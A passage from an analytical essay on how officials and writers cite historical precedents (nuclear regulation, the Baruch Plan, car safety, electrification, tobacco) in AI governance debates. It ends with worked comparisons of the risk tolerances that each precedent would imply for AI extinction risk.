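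Officials who regulate are not always the cautious side in this debate, and a larger study found similar optimism outside Blumenthal's hearings. Migineishvili, Thakur and colleagues (2026), in *Regulating AI*, coded the reports of 18 state committees on AI and found that they gave more weight to benefits than to risks, which they tended to treat briefly and vaguely.

### Product safety, from Washington to Brussels

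At the third hearing, in September 2023, Blumenthal answered colleagues who thought existing laws were enough. In *Blumenthal Delivers Opening Statement at Hearing on Legislating Artificial Intelligence*, published by his office, he said that the country has laws on airline and drug safety, yet nobody thinks they make rules for medical devices or cars unnecessary. The argument shows that general laws can leave gaps, but a critic could accept that and still ask which gap AI falls into. Blumenthal hoped to have legislation by the end of the year, but Congress never enacted his licensing scheme.

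The European Union did pass a law on this pattern. The European Commission proposed the AI Act in 2021 and built most of it on the system that already covered toys, lifts and machinery. Under that system, a manufacturer checks a product against essential safety requirements, documents the evidence, and attaches the CE mark found on most European appliances. For some products, an independent body must do the checking. Industry committees write technical standards, and a manufacturer that follows them is presumed to meet the requirements. Once the product is on sale, the manufacturer monitors it for problems, and national authorities can order a recall.

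The AI Act applies this procedure to systems it classes as high-risk, such as software that sorts job applicants or controls a medical device. It sets heavier duties where the risk is greater. *An Instrument to Evaluate Governance Proposals* (Carvão, Adler and colleagues, 2026) describes this approach as an attempt to balance fundamental rights with innovation and the internal market. The product model has the advantages that inspectors, laboratories and courts already know how to use it and that it doesn't require a new licence for every product.

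The product-safety precedent is also weak on catastrophic risk, because product law requires a thing to be safe for its intended purpose. An inspector can test a toy for parts that a child might swallow, because the purpose of a toy is clear. A general-purpose model has no single purpose, and the worst dangers come from uses that its maker never intended. ChatGPT appeared while the AI Act was still under negotiation, and legislators had to add a separate chapter for general-purpose models. They presumed that a model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations, and they required its developer to assess and reduce such risks. These rules, which have no equivalent in toy safety, are the part of the Act most relevant to extinction, and they borrow less from product law than the rest of it does.

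Michael Veale and Frederik Zuiderveen Borgesius raised another objection in *Demystifying the Draft EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (2021), warning that the private bodies that write technical standards would end up making many of the real decisions, including decisions about rights that engineers have no special authority to settle. Engineers can set a temperature limit for a kettle's handle on technical grounds, but deciding how much unfairness to allow in a hiring system is partly a political matter.

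### The UN and the atomic agency

On 12 June 2023 António Guterres, the UN Secretary-General, said he would favour an AI agency "inspired by what the International Agency of Atomic Energy is today" (Xinhua, *UN chief supports creation of AI watchdog body*, 2023). He was backing a proposal from some AI executives, according to Reuters' *UN chief backs idea of global AI watchdog like nuclear agency* (2023). OpenAI had suggested that such a body could restrict deployment, check compliance with safety standards and track the use of computing power.

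Those powers go further than those of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), so people who propose an IAEA for AI often seem to want a stronger agency than the one they cite. The IAEA sends inspectors to count nuclear material and check that governments have not diverted it to weapons. It does not license reactors, and its safety standards bind a country only if the country adopts them. When North Korea expelled its inspectors in 2002, the agency could report the matter to the Security Council but could not stop the programme, and North Korea tested a bomb four years later.

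A month later, Guterres gave a speech welcoming calls for a new UN body and named three possible models: the IAEA, the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO) and the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC). They do very different jobs. ICAO sets standards for air travel that national governments enforce, while the IPCC reviews climate research and can't issue orders. A government could support one of these models and reject the others, so the list left open the main question of how much power the new body would have.

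The UN bodies that followed had little power. Guterres first set up a group of advisers, whose launch is recorded in the United Nations' *António Guterres (UN Secretary-General) on launching the Secretary-General's Advisory Body*. In August 2025 the General Assembly created a scientific panel on AI and a regular dialogue between governments. The panel resembles the IPCC, the weakest of the three bodies Guterres had cited as models. A Secretary-General can recommend an agency, but only member states can create one, and the states with the most advanced AI had the most to lose from inspectors.

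### Tobacco, oil and the early internet in California

In September 2024 California's governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed a bill that would have made developers of the largest AI models responsible for preventing catastrophic harm. He then asked a group of academics for advice. Unlike most official documents, their *California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (June 2025) describes historical cases at some length and explains what each is meant to show.

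The group draws a lesson about design from the early internet, which engineers built for a small community that mostly trusted each other. Adding security later proved difficult and expensive. The group cites tobacco to show that companies can know about a harm long before the public does. Cigarette makers' own research linked smoking to disease while they publicly denied the link. Oil companies' scientists also projected global warming fairly accurately decades ago, while the industry cast doubt on the science. The group concluded that governments should require transparency from AI developers, protect whistleblowers, encourage outside evaluation and collect reports of serious incidents. That September Newsom signed a law requiring large developers to publish their safety plans and report critical incidents.

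These are cautionary precedents, but they led to fairly mild policies. Nobody in the group proposed treating AI as the state treats cigarettes, with heavy taxes and bans in public places. They used tobacco only as an example of hidden information, and its other differences from software don't matter for that purpose.

The tobacco comparison fits AI less well than it first appears to. In 1994 the heads of the big tobacco companies told Congress under oath that they did not believe nicotine was addictive, whereas the heads of several AI companies have signed a statement on the risk of extinction from AI. AI companies may still hide test results, near misses or a safety team's objections. The case for disclosure has to depend on these details, which outsiders can't check, and the tobacco record shows why an executive's word about them isn't enough.

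### Officials who oppose new rules

Officials who want fewer rules also have a favourite internet precedent, from the decade before social media. Ted Cruz of Texas, who chairs the Senate Commerce Committee, told a hearing in May 2025 that the American internet had flourished because Congress and President Clinton chose a light touch in the 1990s, while Europe regulated and fell behind. He promised a bill modelled on that approach, and in September he introduced one that would let AI companies apply for temporary waivers from federal rules. According to Carvão and colleagues, one side of the American debate credits the policies of the 1990s with creating the modern information economy, and the other blames the freedom from liability in those policies for damage to mental health and democracy.

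Cruz has good evidence for the growth. The Clinton administration said in 1997 that the private sector should lead, and American companies came to dominate the web. But this light regulation followed twenty years in which the government paid for most of the network. Federal rules in the 1990s also required telephone companies to carry calls to internet providers on reasonable terms, which helped the dial-up boom. For AI policy, the period supports patience with new firms and some public investment. It is poor evidence about catastrophe because a 1990s website could do only limited harm.

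Vice President JD Vance made a similar argument in Paris in February 2025, at a summit that grew out of earlier meetings on AI safety. He told the other governments that nobody would win the AI future by "hand-wringing about safety". He said AI might bring an industrial revolution on the scale of the steam engine or Bessemer steel, but not if excessive regulation deterred innovators from taking risks.

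The steam engine is a surprising choice for this argument. Boilers on American steamboats blew up so often in the first half of the nineteenth century that Congress, which had hardly ever regulated a private industry for safety, passed laws in 1838 and 1852. The first was weak, but the second required pressure tests, licensed engineers and federal inspections on board. In *Bursting Boilers and the Federal Power* (1966), the historian John Burke treats the second law as a success that saved lives. Steam power still transformed the economy. Vance could fairly reply that Congress waited until it understood why boilers burst, which would be an argument for delay, though thousands of passengers died because of the wait.

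Vance also cited a cautionary precedent, the cheap surveillance cameras and 5G equipment that authoritarian governments had subsidised and exported. He warned the summit that partnering with such governments on AI would let them into a country's information infrastructure. Someone who dismisses fears about AI safety can still cite precedents to warn of a different danger, in this case dependence on China.

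In November 2025 President Trump signed an order creating the Genesis Mission. Migineishvili and colleagues explain that it allows agencies to share federal scientific data with private technology firms for AI-driven analysis. The order calls for a national effort "comparable in urgency and ambition to the Manhattan Project". Safety advocates cite that project for its dangers, but the order cites it only for its speed and scale. Trump was not using it to argue about risk, so it is not strictly a permissive or a cautionary precedent. The Manhattan Project was also a secret, government-owned programme, which makes it an odd model for sharing public data with private companies.

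| Date | Speaker and forum | Precedent | Lesson drawn | Power sought or resisted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| May 2023 | Blumenthal, Senate hearing | Social media | Congress should act before harms spread | Sought testing, disclosure and liability, and later licensing |
| May 2023 | Graham, same hearing | Nuclear Regulatory Commission | Dangerous technology needs a licence | Sought an agency that can withdraw licences |
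| June 2023 | Guterres, press conference | International Atomic Energy Agency | A global risk needs a global body | Favoured a new agency |
| February 2025 | Vance, Paris summit | Steam engine and Bessemer steel | Great gains depend on taking risks | Resisted safety regulation |
| May 2025 | Cruz, Senate hearing | The 1990s internet | A light touch brings growth | Resisted new rules and sought waivers from old ones |
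| June 2025 | California working group, report | Tobacco, fossil fuels, early internet | Companies may hide harms, and early designs last | Sought transparency and incident reports |
| November 2025 | Trump, executive order | Manhattan Project | A national effort can succeed quickly | Directed federal laboratories and data towards AI |

### Do officials cite the tools they already have?

Officials may have chosen these precedents to support conclusions they already held, but their experience could also explain the choice. A regulator who has spent a career working with certain laws may see every new problem as one those laws could handle. If experience is the explanation, the cases officials cite should vary with their legal powers and not with their politics.

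The EU is the clearest case in favour. Its treaties give it broad authority to harmonise the rules for goods and services sold across its internal market, but no comparable general power to legislate on fundamental rights. Product safety law was therefore the natural form for an AI law, even for officials mainly concerned about discrimination. The Genesis Mission also fits. The Department of Energy, which runs it, inherited several of its laboratories from the Manhattan Project, and the order mentions this.

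Congressional committees show a weaker version of the same pattern. In June 2026 Elizabeth Warren, the senior Democrat on the committee that oversees banks, warned that debt-financed AI projects could cause a crash, after which taxpayers might have to pay for a rescue (Senate Banking Committee, 2026). Witnesses seem to know that appealing to a committee's own field works. Ramzanali (2025), testifying before the House Energy and Commerce Committee, reminded members that their committee had once protected farmers and small businesses from the railroads. Because he was a witness, his choice shows that speakers fit precedents to a committee's history, but not that the members thought of railroads themselves.

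Experience explains the senators' choice of social media as a precedent better than legal powers do. They cited it precisely because they lacked the legal tools, and they wanted to create a new agency. Durbin's committee had approved four bills on the online abuse of children the week before the first hearing, and Marsha Blackburn had worked with Blumenthal on children's online safety for nearly four years. Blackburn, whose state includes Nashville, also brought up Napster, the file-sharing service that cost musicians a lot of money. Blumenthal and Hawley had both been state attorneys general, and Blumenthal said this had left them with "a deep and abiding affection" for that office's enforcement powers. That background probably helps explain why liability and private lawsuits feature so heavily in their plans.

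Guterres doesn't fit very well either, since he has no inspectors and cannot create an agency. He did have an institutional interest, though, as he argued that the United Nations was the ideal place to set global standards on AI. The steam engine, Vance's precedent, has no obvious connection with any power of his office.

The clearest test is the Senate Commerce Committee, where Cruz is chairman and Maria Cantwell of Washington is the senior Democrat. Both deal with the same laws and industry. Cruz cites the internet as a triumph of regulatory restraint and supported a ten-year moratorium on state AI rules, which Congress rejected in 2025. At a hearing on children's screen time, Cantwell argued that Congress "cannot tell states to stand down" and cited its failure to act on social media, according to the committee's *Experts Tell Committee AI Presents Greater Risk to Children than Social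 Media*. Their committee work may well explain why both cited the internet, but it can't explain why they drew opposite lessons from it. The likelier causes of that difference are their politics, their interests or their beliefs about AI.

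## One technology cited for opposite conclusions

Ted Cruz and Maria Cantwell both cited the internet, but Cruz meant the 1990s, when websites spread under light rules, and Cantwell meant the years when social media reached children. Anyone who cites a technology with a long history has to choose an episode from it, and the episode can matter more to the argument than the technology. Nuclear technology, cars and electricity also have histories long enough to give both sides something to cite.

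### Five nuclear episodes

People who compare AI with nuclear technology may mean the wartime bomb project, the failed 1946 attempt to put atomic energy under international control, or the treaties that later slowed the spread of the bomb. They may also mean civilian reactors, either because regulators made them safer or because American utilities stopped building them.

In *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025), Sophia Hatz, a peace researcher at Uppsala University, reviewed 43 works that use this history to draw lessons for AI. She searched two academic databases, a preprint server and the web for English-language articles and reports, combining "artificial intelligence" with terms such as "arms control", "nonproliferation" and "atoms for peace". She also checked the reference lists of the works she chose. Each work had to be mainly about AI risk or governance and draw explicitly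 on the nuclear domain. She excluded works that made no recommendations, that discussed the comparison without examining a nuclear case or theory, or whose only proposal was that existing law should cover military AI.

Hatz sorted the works into four problem areas: the early development of a transformative technology, international security and strategy, international institutions and agreements, and safety regulation within a country. The problem an author is working on explains much of their choice of episode. Toby Ord, for instance, wanted to know whether developers could leave safety work until just before powerful AI arrives. He looked at Soviet spying on the Manhattan Project and concluded that leaks would keep rivals close behind and leave very little time. Akash Wasil and colleagues wanted a rule for AI developers and took one from reactor safety that requires developers to show that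 certain risks stay below preset thresholds. Hatz also finds that early studies tended to concentrate on the 1940s, while recent ones more often use later treaties and regulators.

None of her four areas covers the reactors America never built. This doesn't show that scholars avoided the subject, because the search terms she lists are mostly about treaties and institutions. Andreessen's manifesto would not have qualified for the review either, since AI governance is not its main subject. The review also can't show how many researchers considered the nuclear comparison and dropped it.

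The American plan of 1946 for international control of nuclear technology can support several lessons. In *International Control of Powerful Technology*, Zaidi and Dafoe (2021) describe how a US government committee under Dean Acheson and David Lilienthal began studying international control that January. Consultants led by Oppenheimer drafted the committee's proposal, under which an international body would control the raw materials and have a monopoly on all dangerous nuclear work. Los Alamos National Laboratory explains that the proposal relied on openness and cooperation more than on immediate punishment. Bernard Baruch, who presented the American plan to the United Nations in June, added punishments that no country could veto. The Soviet Union answered with its own plan within days, and the talks had failed by the end of the year.

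Signore Galilei's blog essay *The failed plan to centralize the world's nukes* (2026) suggests that one powerful monopoly may be far less feasible than partial, targeted enforcement. *Cold War to Code War* (2024), by the campaign group ControlAI, concludes that countries resist giving up sovereignty, so a new attempt should start with measures that build trust. According to Hatz, Boudreaux and colleagues blame the plan's failure on the Soviet belief that it would preserve American dominance, and they warn against AI proposals that lock in one country's lead. Emery-Xu and colleagues still think something like the original committee's idea may be worth reviving.

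These lessons don't all conflict, but they lead to different policies. Zaidi and Dafoe think the plan had more than enough reasons to fail, which makes it hard to single out one lesson as the right one. ControlAI also says the plan proposed complete American disarmament, but doesn't explain that the United States would have kept its bombs until the controls were working. That arrangement was one of the main Soviet objections, and a country behind in AI might object to a similar plan for the same reason.

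People also draw opposite conclusions from the nuclear treaty system. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025), which proposes a "pause button" for AI, counts the Non-Proliferation Treaty and the IAEA among its strongest precedents because nations agreed on rules and inspectors verify compliance. Kapoor and Narayanan cite the same system to show how much work it takes to restrict a technology. Both have a case, since most countries have never built a nuclear weapon, but India, Pakistan and Israel stayed outside the treaty and built them. Boudreaux and colleagues think the treaty became possible only once the superpowers could destroy each other and both gained from keeping nuclear weapons away from other countries. If they are right, an AI treaty may have to wait until the leading countries see a similar interest in restraint.

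| Episode | Who cites it | Lesson drawn | What the lesson leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manhattan Project | Trump's Genesis Mission order | A national effort can succeed quickly | The danger of what it built |
| Manhattan Project | Zhao | Rivalry leads people to take terrible risks | The physicists' calculations before Trinity |
| Baruch Plan | ControlAI | International control needs trust first | America would have disarmed last |
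| Non-proliferation treaty | *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* | Nations can agree on rules and verify them | Several states built bombs outside it |
| Non-proliferation treaty | Kapoor and Narayanan | Restricting access is costly and tends to fail | Most states never built a bomb |
| Reactor regulation | Senator Lindsey Graham | A dangerous technology needs a licence | The reactors that utilities cancelled |
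| Stalled nuclear power | Andreessen | Caution can be the catastrophe | Rising costs and slow growth in demand |

### When a poor match is not a sign of bias

Critics of the nuclear comparison say AI is too different from nuclear technology for the comparison to help. AI is hard to detect because it is software, private companies build most of it, and it has uses across the whole economy. Hatz accepts these differences, but her main finding is that people often use the comparison for purposes that don't require a close match.

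Some writers borrow concepts from nuclear history. Hendrycks and colleagues adapted mutual assured destruction into "Mutual Assured AI Malfunction", in which rival powers hold back from a race to superintelligence because each could attack the other's AI infrastructure. Others use the history to warn about what won't work, and the lesson may come from a difference between the technologies. Inspectors can count nuclear material but would struggle to count software, so some researchers want to track chips instead. The history can also make ambitious proposals easier to discuss. The physicist Niels Bohr took his concerns about the bomb and a possible arms race to Churchill and Roosevelt in 1944, so people who propose international control of AI can at least say that serious people have considered such ideas before.

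Hatz's finding weakens the inference that, because any careful person would see that AI is not much like a bomb, whoever chose the comparison must have wanted a frightening conclusion. That inference works only if the speaker's argument depends on the likeness. Zaidi and Dafoe start by listing seven ways in which AI differs from nuclear technology and four ways in which the 1940s differ from today, which they probably wouldn't have done if they were using the comparison to sneak in a conclusion. They also warn that they are studying a single case, in which one large shock could have changed the outcome, so they pay more attention to how officials formed their beliefs than to what eventually happened.

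The defence doesn't cover every use, though. When Amodei compared chip sales to arming North Korea, he was making a claim about how dangerous the sales were, so the likeness does matter. People can also abuse the defence by making an alarming comparison and then, when someone objects, saying they only wanted to broaden the discussion. This excuse is more believable if the original text used the comparison that way. Hatz works partly at a centre for nuclear disarmament, so it isn't surprising that she finds nuclear history useful, but her examples are convincing on their own.

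Some authors draw on more than one technology. In *Three Lenses on the AI Revolution*, Makrehchi (2025) uses nuclear technology to think about the worst outcomes, the Industrial Revolution to think about work and growth, and fifty years of computing to think about how products spread. He ends up wanting both support for innovation and strong safety rules. The comparisons can coexist because each answers a different question, and someone who cites only one may be interested only in that question.

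### Cars before and after 1966

OpenAI's history of the car begins with the Red Flag Act and moves on to American success. PYMNTS's *OpenAI ‘Blueprint’ Calls on US to ‘Act Big’ on AI* quotes the blueprint's foreword, which credits "public-sector enlightenment" with economic benefits and, as the First World War approached, national security benefits. In 1917, the year the United States entered that war, 9,630 people died on American roads, according to the Federal Highway Administration's table *Motor Vehicle Traffic Fatalities, 1900* (2026). That was about 31 deaths per 100 million miles driven, roughly 28 times today's rate.

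In 1965 Ralph Nader's book *Unsafe at Any Speed* accused carmakers of neglecting safety. The next year Congress passed the National Traffic and Motor Vehicle Safety Act, which required the federal government to set safety standards for new cars. By then Americans had been driving for more than sixty years, and the annual figures from 1900 to 1965 add up to about 1.49 million traffic deaths.

| Year | Deaths | Deaths per 100 million miles |
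|---|---|---|
| 1921 | 13,253 | 24.08 |
| 1961 | 36,285 | 4.92 |
| 1966 | 50,894 | 5.50 |
| 1976 | 45,523 | 3.25 |
| 2024 | 39,254 | 1.19 |
| 2025 (estimate) | 36,640 | 1.10 |

The 2025 estimate comes from *Early Estimate of Motor Vehicle Traffic Fatalities and Fatality Rate in 2025* (2026) by NHTSA, the federal road safety agency.

A safety advocate can use these figures to argue that the country waited far too long. At the 1966 death rate per mile, about 181,000 Americans would have died on the roads in 2024, over four times the actual number. The standards also didn't stop people from buying cars. The number of registered vehicles rose from 94 million in 1966 to 298 million in 2024.

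But the same table supports a good accelerationist reply. Between 1921 and 1961, before the Act, the death rate fell by 80 percent, or about 4 percent a year. Between 1966 and 2024 it fell by 78 percent, but over a longer period, so the annual decline was under 3 percent. On these figures alone, cars became safer faster without federal standards than with them.

The advocate could answer that the rate had started to rise again, by 12 percent between 1961 and 1966, and that it then fell by about 5 percent a year in the decade after the Act. Some of that fall had other causes, since the rate dropped sharply in 1974, when fuel was scarce and a new national speed limit took effect. In the early decades, states already licensed drivers and cities put up traffic lights, and the easiest improvements probably came first. Since 1976 the count has also left out people who die more than thirty days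 after a crash, which makes the later figures look slightly better. The Act very likely saved many lives, but the national figures can't show how many.

Speakers can choose the measure as well as the period. In 1937, 37,819 Americans died on the roads. More died in 2024, but Americans drove twelve times as far that year. A speaker can quote the number of deaths to show that cars are still dangerous, or the deaths per mile to show progress.

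When Blumenthal cited cars in September 2023, he was referring to a later part of this history, when the industry already had safety rules. OpenAI was describing an industry that government had helped to grow.

### Electricity in the streets

Huang and Andreessen cite electricity for its benefits, while Narayanan and Kapoor cite it for how slowly those benefits came. Clarke and Cooke (2022), in *The ‘Old AI’*, focus on accidents caused by electricity. Neither is a historian, they spent about two weeks on the research, and Sam Clarke thought the post more likely than not to contain an important error, so its details warrant some caution.

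In the 1880s electricity companies hung high-voltage wires over New York's streets. In 1889 a lineman died in a tangle of them above a lunchtime crowd that included several city aldermen. Newspapers printed headlines such as "Electric Wire Slaughter", and some residents refused to have doorbell wires in their homes. The companies went to court to resist regulation, but the city still moved its wires underground. According to Clarke and Cooke, most of the city's electrical network was off for a short period during this work, and people celebrated the New Year mostly by candlelight and gaslight.

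Andreessen includes electric lighting in his list of irrational panics. Some people feared their doorbells, which supports his view, but the fear of overhead wires was justified, and burying the wires dealt with the danger. Someone searching the New York papers of 1889 could find either a foolish alarm or a sensible one.

Some of the alarm also came from businesses that stood to gain from it. Thomas Edison, whose company used direct current, cited the deaths to argue for banning his competitors' alternating current. He opposed burying the wires, which Clarke and Cooke consider the right answer for both kinds of current, and said it would only move the deaths into manholes, houses and shops. Gas companies also encouraged the fear, although gas lamps caused more fires and deaths than electric ones. An accelerationist could reasonably cite Edison as a businessman who used safety to get rid of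 his rivals, but the wires were killing people regardless of his motives.

Insurers wrote many of the early rules. New York's fire underwriters published standards for installing wires in 1881, and insurers charged less for buildings that followed them. In 1898 Underwriters Laboratories, a testing organisation, published a list of approved devices. This is a good precedent for people who want the market to handle AI safety. But fires were common enough for insurers to estimate their cost and small enough for them to pay the claims, and neither would be true of a global catastrophe.

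Britain's experience with electricity also complicates OpenAI's story about British regulation and cars. Private companies hadn't built a national grid, so Britain fell behind the United States and paid more for power. In 1926 Parliament created a public board to build one, and Clarke and Cooke say Britain caught up with the best American practice nine years later. Taking over part of the industry was a bigger intervention than a speed limit, and it helped the industry.

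Clarke and Cooke are unusually open about using precedents to persuade. They note that a meter records how much electricity each household uses and a fuse box limits how much it can draw at once. They suggest that comparing AI to electricity may help make monitoring of computing power seem reasonable. They already supported such policies, so they clearly chose the precedent for its effect. The comparison might still be a good one, and readers can judge it more easily knowing why it was chosen.

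### A test for readers

Readers can check for selective history by identifying the lesson a speaker draws from a technology and then seeing whether the speaker mentions the episode in its history that an informed opponent would cite. A speaker who responds to the opposing episode does better than one who only mentions it. The test works best on full texts. It can show that an account is one-sided but not why, since the speaker may not have heard of the other episode.

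OpenAI's blueprint uses the American car industry to show that government should help a new technology to grow. The other side cites the Act of 1966, which led to federal crash standards. The help described in the blueprint's foreword has little to do with such standards. OpenAI's choice is odd, because the Act would have been a better precedent for what it wanted. The Act prevented states from setting their own conflicting standards for new cars, which is close to the pre-emption OpenAI was asking for. However, the federal standards were compulsory, while OpenAI was proposing that developers take part voluntarily.

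Andreessen's manifesto cites nuclear power to show the harm caution does, and it also brings up the obvious counterexample, the atomic bomb. Hagy (2023), in *Marc Andreessen’s ‘Techno-Optimist Manifesto’ says the myth of Frankenstein*, picked out his line about Oppenheimer, Frankenstein and the Terminator. Frankenstein and the Terminator are fictional, but Oppenheimer's bombs destroyed two cities. Andreessen praises the bomb as a shield but never treats it as a warning, so mentioning it does little to address the opposing argument.

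ControlAI does better at addressing objections. Its essay describes several times when nuclear war came close, including a 1983 NATO exercise that Soviet leaders feared was cover for an attack, and calls for an international body to stop dangerous AI systems from spreading. ControlAI admits that the world tried this in 1946 and failed, discusses why, and changes its proposal accordingly. It suggests starting with outside audits and shared technical standards, much as the arms talks of the 1970s started with ways for each side to check on the other. It also concedes that those talks didn't shrink the arsenals, which kept growing into the 1980s. The essay addresses the objection that control is hard to achieve, but it never mentions stalled nuclear power and so leaves out the objection that control can lead to deaths.

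Among those who favor regulation, Lindsey Graham handled the nuclear precedent well for someone speaking at a hearing, mentioning both the bomb and the promise of nuclear power when he asked for an AI licensing agency. But the reactors America never built count against his proposal, and since he hopes nuclear power will help the climate, he has a particular reason to ask how much the licensing system was responsible.

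## How the choice of precedent sets the acceptable level of risk

Lindsey Graham wanted the federal government to license AI as the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) licenses reactors, but he didn't say how safe a system would have to be to get a licence. The NRC has published safety figures for reactors, and several other precedents in the debate have figures too. Anyone who applies one of these figures to AI sets a risk tolerance, the highest probability of a stated harm that a person or institution will accept.

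| Precedent | Figure | What it measures | Limit or endured |
|---|---|---|---|
| US roads, 2024 | 1 in 8,700 | A resident's chance of dying in a crash in one year | Endured |
| US reactors, early death | 1 in 2 million | Yearly chance for an average person living within a mile | Goal |
| US reactors, cancer death | 1 in 500,000 | Yearly chance for an average person living within 10 miles | Goal |
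| US reactors, core damage | 1 in 10,000 | Chance per reactor per year | Benchmark |
| US reactors, large release of radiation | 1 in 1 million | Chance per reactor per year | Guideline |
| Airliners | 1 in 1 billion | Chance per flight hour of each catastrophic system failure | Guideline |
| Trinity | 3 in 1 million | Chance that one test would destroy the earth | Limit that Arthur Compton reportedly recalled |
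| Nuclear war | 1 in 100,000 | Yearly chance of an existential catastrophe | Endured |
| Engineered pandemic | 1 in 3,000 | The same | Endured |
| Natural pandemic | 1 in 1 million | The same | Endured |

The road figure is 39,254 deaths divided by about 340 million people. The last three rows are Toby Ord's estimates in *The Precipice* of the chance of an existential catastrophe (extinction or a permanent collapse) over the next hundred years, divided by a hundred to give yearly figures. They are one philosopher's judgements, and the chance of a nuclear war or pandemic of any size is much higher.

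### Where the official figures come from

The reactor figures appear in the NRC's *Development of Safety Goals and Implementation of the Safety Goal Policy*, a history the agency published in August 2025. In 1986 the commission decided that reactor accidents should add no more than 0.1 percent to the risk of accidental death that a plant's neighbours already face, and set the same limit for cancer deaths. Kadak (2008), in lecture notes for an MIT nuclear engineering course, converts these limits into annual risks of 5 in 10 million for accidental death and 2 in a million for death from cancer.

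The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's safety goals are not legal limits. A plant gets its licence by complying with detailed regulations, and in 1990 the commission said risk estimates were still too uncertain to serve as licensing standards. The Nuclear Innovation Alliance's *Comprehensive Risk Metrics for Nuclear Reactor Regulation* (2024) discusses a proposed rule that would require an overall measure of risk for advanced reactors, and calls this requirement a departure from earlier practice.

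The goals also leave out sabotage and the theft of nuclear material, because the commission saw no basis for measuring those risks. This is a serious gap for anyone who wants to apply them to AI. Two of the harms people fear most from AI are a terrorist using a model to make a weapon and a system working against its developers, and both are closer to sabotage than to an accidental equipment failure.

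The aircraft figure, which sounds like the strictest in the table, was derived from an accident rate that passengers already faced. According to the FAA's *AC 25.1309-1B*, British regulators calculated it in the 1960s while certifying Concorde. They put the rate of severe accidents at about one per million flight hours. They guessed that faults in aircraft systems caused a tenth of these, or one per 10 million hours. Then they assumed that an aircraft's systems could fail catastrophically in no more than a hundred ways, and gave each an equal share of that rate, or one per billion hours.

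Carrying that number over to AI gives a strangely loose limit. If all hundred failures together may happen once in 10 million hours, a system that runs all year, or 8,760 hours, is allowed about a 1 in 1,100 chance of catastrophe a year, which is a higher risk than on the roads. For an airliner, "catastrophic" means a failure that kills two or more people, usually with the loss of the plane. The FAA warns that its values "do not represent FAA accident-rate goals or expectations". It also requires that no single failure be able to cause a catastrophe, however unlikely the failure seems. People who cite aviation, as Dario Amodei does, would do better to borrow that rule than the number.

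### The road and reactor figures applied to AI

For a catastrophe that kills everyone, each person's chance of dying in it equals the chance that it happens. A limit on a person's yearly risk of death can therefore be used directly as a limit on the yearly probability of extinction.

- Roads: 39,254 ÷ 340,000,000 = 0.000115, or about 1 in 8,700 a year.
- Reactors: 0.1 percent of a background accident risk of 0.0005 = 0.0000005, or 1 in 2 million a year.

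| Standard | Yearly limit on extinction | Chance over a century | Average deaths a year among 8 billion people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Roads | 1 in 8,700 | About 1.1 percent | About 920,000 |
| Reactors | 1 in 2 million | 0.005 percent | 4,000 |

The road limit allows about 230 times as much risk as the reactor limit. The choice between them matters only to someone whose own estimate of the danger falls between the two. Evan Hubinger's estimate of 10 percent within a decade is about 1 percent a year, roughly 90 times the road limit, so he would have to refuse the risk under either precedent. Marc Andreessen thinks the risk is close to zero, so on his view AI would pass both tests. But the choice would matter to someone who sees a 1 in 1,000 chance of extinction over the next fifty years, or 1 in 50,000 a year, which is well below the road limit but forty times the reactor limit.

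The limit based on road deaths also changes over time. For 1937, when the country had about 129 million people, the same calculation gives about 1 in 3,400. NHTSA's *Early Estimate of Motor Vehicle Traffic Fatalities and Fatality Rate* puts deaths in the first quarter of 2026 at 7,770, about 4 percent fewer than a year earlier. If road deaths set the standard for AI, each safer year on the roads would make that standard stricter, without anyone having decided anything about AI.

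### Many separate deaths and one extinction

The conversion treats 920,000 deaths a year as equivalent to a 1 in 8,700 annual chance of everyone dying at once. The averages are equal, but road deaths happen in many separate crashes, and the yearly total barely changes. Insurers pay, engineers study the wrecks, and the rest of the population carries on. Extinction would cause no deaths until the year it happened, when everyone would die. The average also leaves out everyone who would have lived later.

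Nuclear engineers faced a smaller version of this problem and responded with two kinds of limit. In May 1981 the Atomic Industrial Forum, a trade association, proposed that no neighbour of a plant should face more than a 1 in 100,000 chance per year of dying because of it. It also proposed that a 1,000-megawatt plant should cause no more than 0.1 deaths a year on average across the whole population. The two limits are reasonably consistent for a real reactor, since few people live close to it.

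If a plant's only possible accident would kill all 8 billion people, the individual limit would allow a 1 in 100,000 chance of that accident each year, or an average of 80,000 deaths a year. The population limit would allow an average of 0.1 deaths a year, which means a chance of 1 in 80 billion. The industry's two proposed limits therefore differ by a factor of 800,000 for an extinction accident, and anyone who quotes only the individual limit has chosen the far more permissive one.

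An accelerationist could fairly object that AI should be worth much more than one power station. Suppose it is worth as much as all the world's electricity, which is about the output of 3,500 such plants running continuously. The population limit then allows 350 deaths a year, or a 1 in 23 million yearly chance of extinction. Even with that generous assumption, the limit is over ten times stricter than the NRC's goal for early deaths and allows thousands of times less risk than people accept on the roads.

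In 1980 the NRC's Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards proposed going further by giving extra weight to accidents that kill many people immediately, using what it called a risk aversion coefficient of 1.2. If the coefficient is a power, as it usually is in such formulas, an accident that killed 1,000 people would count as about 4,000 separate deaths, and the extinction of 8 billion people would count as nearly 100 times that many. The commission left this weighting out of its final goals. People disagree about whether it is rational to care more about a thousand deaths together than a thousand apart, but the case is stronger for extinction because humanity's future would also be lost.

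### Does tolerating one risk license another?

In 1981 Chauncey Starr of the Electric Power Research Institute, an industry research body, suggested an upper bound on reactor risk of about 1 in 10,000 per person per year, close to the road death rate, because people normally accept risks of that size in routine living. He also proposed a much lower target for designers, to leave a margin for error. The NRC's goal for early deaths is 200 times stricter than his upper bound. Starr knew that the comparison had limits, since in 1969 he had estimated that people accept risks they choose about a thousand times more readily than risks that others impose on them.

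Risks add up, which is a problem for using one tolerated risk to justify another. Suppose the world tolerates a 1 in 10,000 yearly chance of extinction from nuclear war, and AI developers cite this to justify adding the same chance. The total is now 2 in 10,000, and the makers of the next dangerous technology have two precedents to cite. With ten such technologies, the chance of extinction would be nearly 10 percent a century, even though each one added no more risk than nuclear war did. Compton's three in a million has the same problem if companies apply it to each large training run, because the chance of disaster over a thousand runs would be about 0.3 percent.

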